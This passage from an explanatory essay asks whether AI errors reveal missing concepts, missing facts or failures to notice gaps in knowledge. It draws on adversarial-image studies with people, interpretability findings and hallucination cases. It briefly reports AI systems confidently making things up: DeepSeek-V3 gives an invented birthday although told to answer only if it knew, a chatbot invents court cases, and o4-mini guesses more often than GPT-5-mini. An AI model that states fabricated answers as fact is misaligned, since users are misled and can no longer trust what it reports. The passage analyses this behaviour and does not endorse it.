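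Images altered to fool classifiers also have some effect on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed people images for less than a tenth of a second. Changes designed to fool several classifiers also made people more likely to choose the wrong label. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit. They altered one copy of a picture to push a classifier towards "cat" and another copy to push it towards a different label, such as "truck", then asked people which copy looked more like a cat. People chose the "cat" copy more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than two steps out of 255.

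The effect on people is much weaker than on classifiers. People in the second experiment had to choose between two pictures that didn't look like cats, and their answers shifted only slightly. LabSix's changes made "dog" the top label in Google's service, while people still saw skiers. Human confabulation is also narrower than a chatbot's, since healthy people rarely invent six detailed court cases and sincerely believe they are real. The human experiments show that someone who has all the relevant concepts can still make a confident, absurd error, so such an error doesn't by itself prove that the concepts are missing. The experiments don't show that models understand what they write.

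### A missing concept, a missing fact or a missing warning

DeepSeek-V3 gave a real calendar date each time it invented a birthday for Adam Kalai. It used the idea of a birthday correctly but lacked the date of his. It also failed to detect this gap, although the prompt had told it to answer only if it knew.

A system that lacks a concept should fail in many different situations that require it, as the orbit network did with gravity in every sample. One wrong answer is weak evidence that a concept is missing, and good performance on a familiar task doesn't rule it out. The orbit network made almost no mistakes on the task it was trained on, so researchers couldn't see that it lacked the concept of gravity until they gave it a new task.

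A missing fact is easier to identify. If the model answers similar questions correctly, and corrects its wrong answer once the prompt supplies the information, it probably lacked the fact or failed to recall it. The test with scientists' profiles worked this way. Separate questions about the same facts can then show whether the model had already learned them.

Failing to detect a gap in knowledge is a separate fault from the gap itself, and developers can reduce it without teaching the model anything new. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini answered about the same number of SimpleQA questions correctly, but o4-mini guessed far more often. Their similar accuracy suggests that this difference in guessing does not reflect a large difference in understanding.

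The warning can also fail when the concepts and some of the facts are present. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for a familiar name could suppress the tendency to decline. With mirages, a question that implied an image was enough to make models describe one. Cao and colleagues found that the Othello network's internal activity differed somewhat after illegal moves. A detector that measured how much the activity changed from one move to the next ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, and about 75% when it used features extracted from the activity. A network can therefore contain a faint sign that something has gone wrong without using it.

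The altered photograph of the skiers is better evidence about a model's concepts than an invented birthday. A model couldn't have worked out Kalai's birthday by reasoning, but the picture still contained everything needed to recognise the skiers. If Google's service relied on non-robust features, as seems likely, it had learned to use the label "dog" partly for a pattern that people can't see. Its concept of a dog, if it had one, was therefore different from a person's, even though it would label almost every ordinary photograph as a person would.
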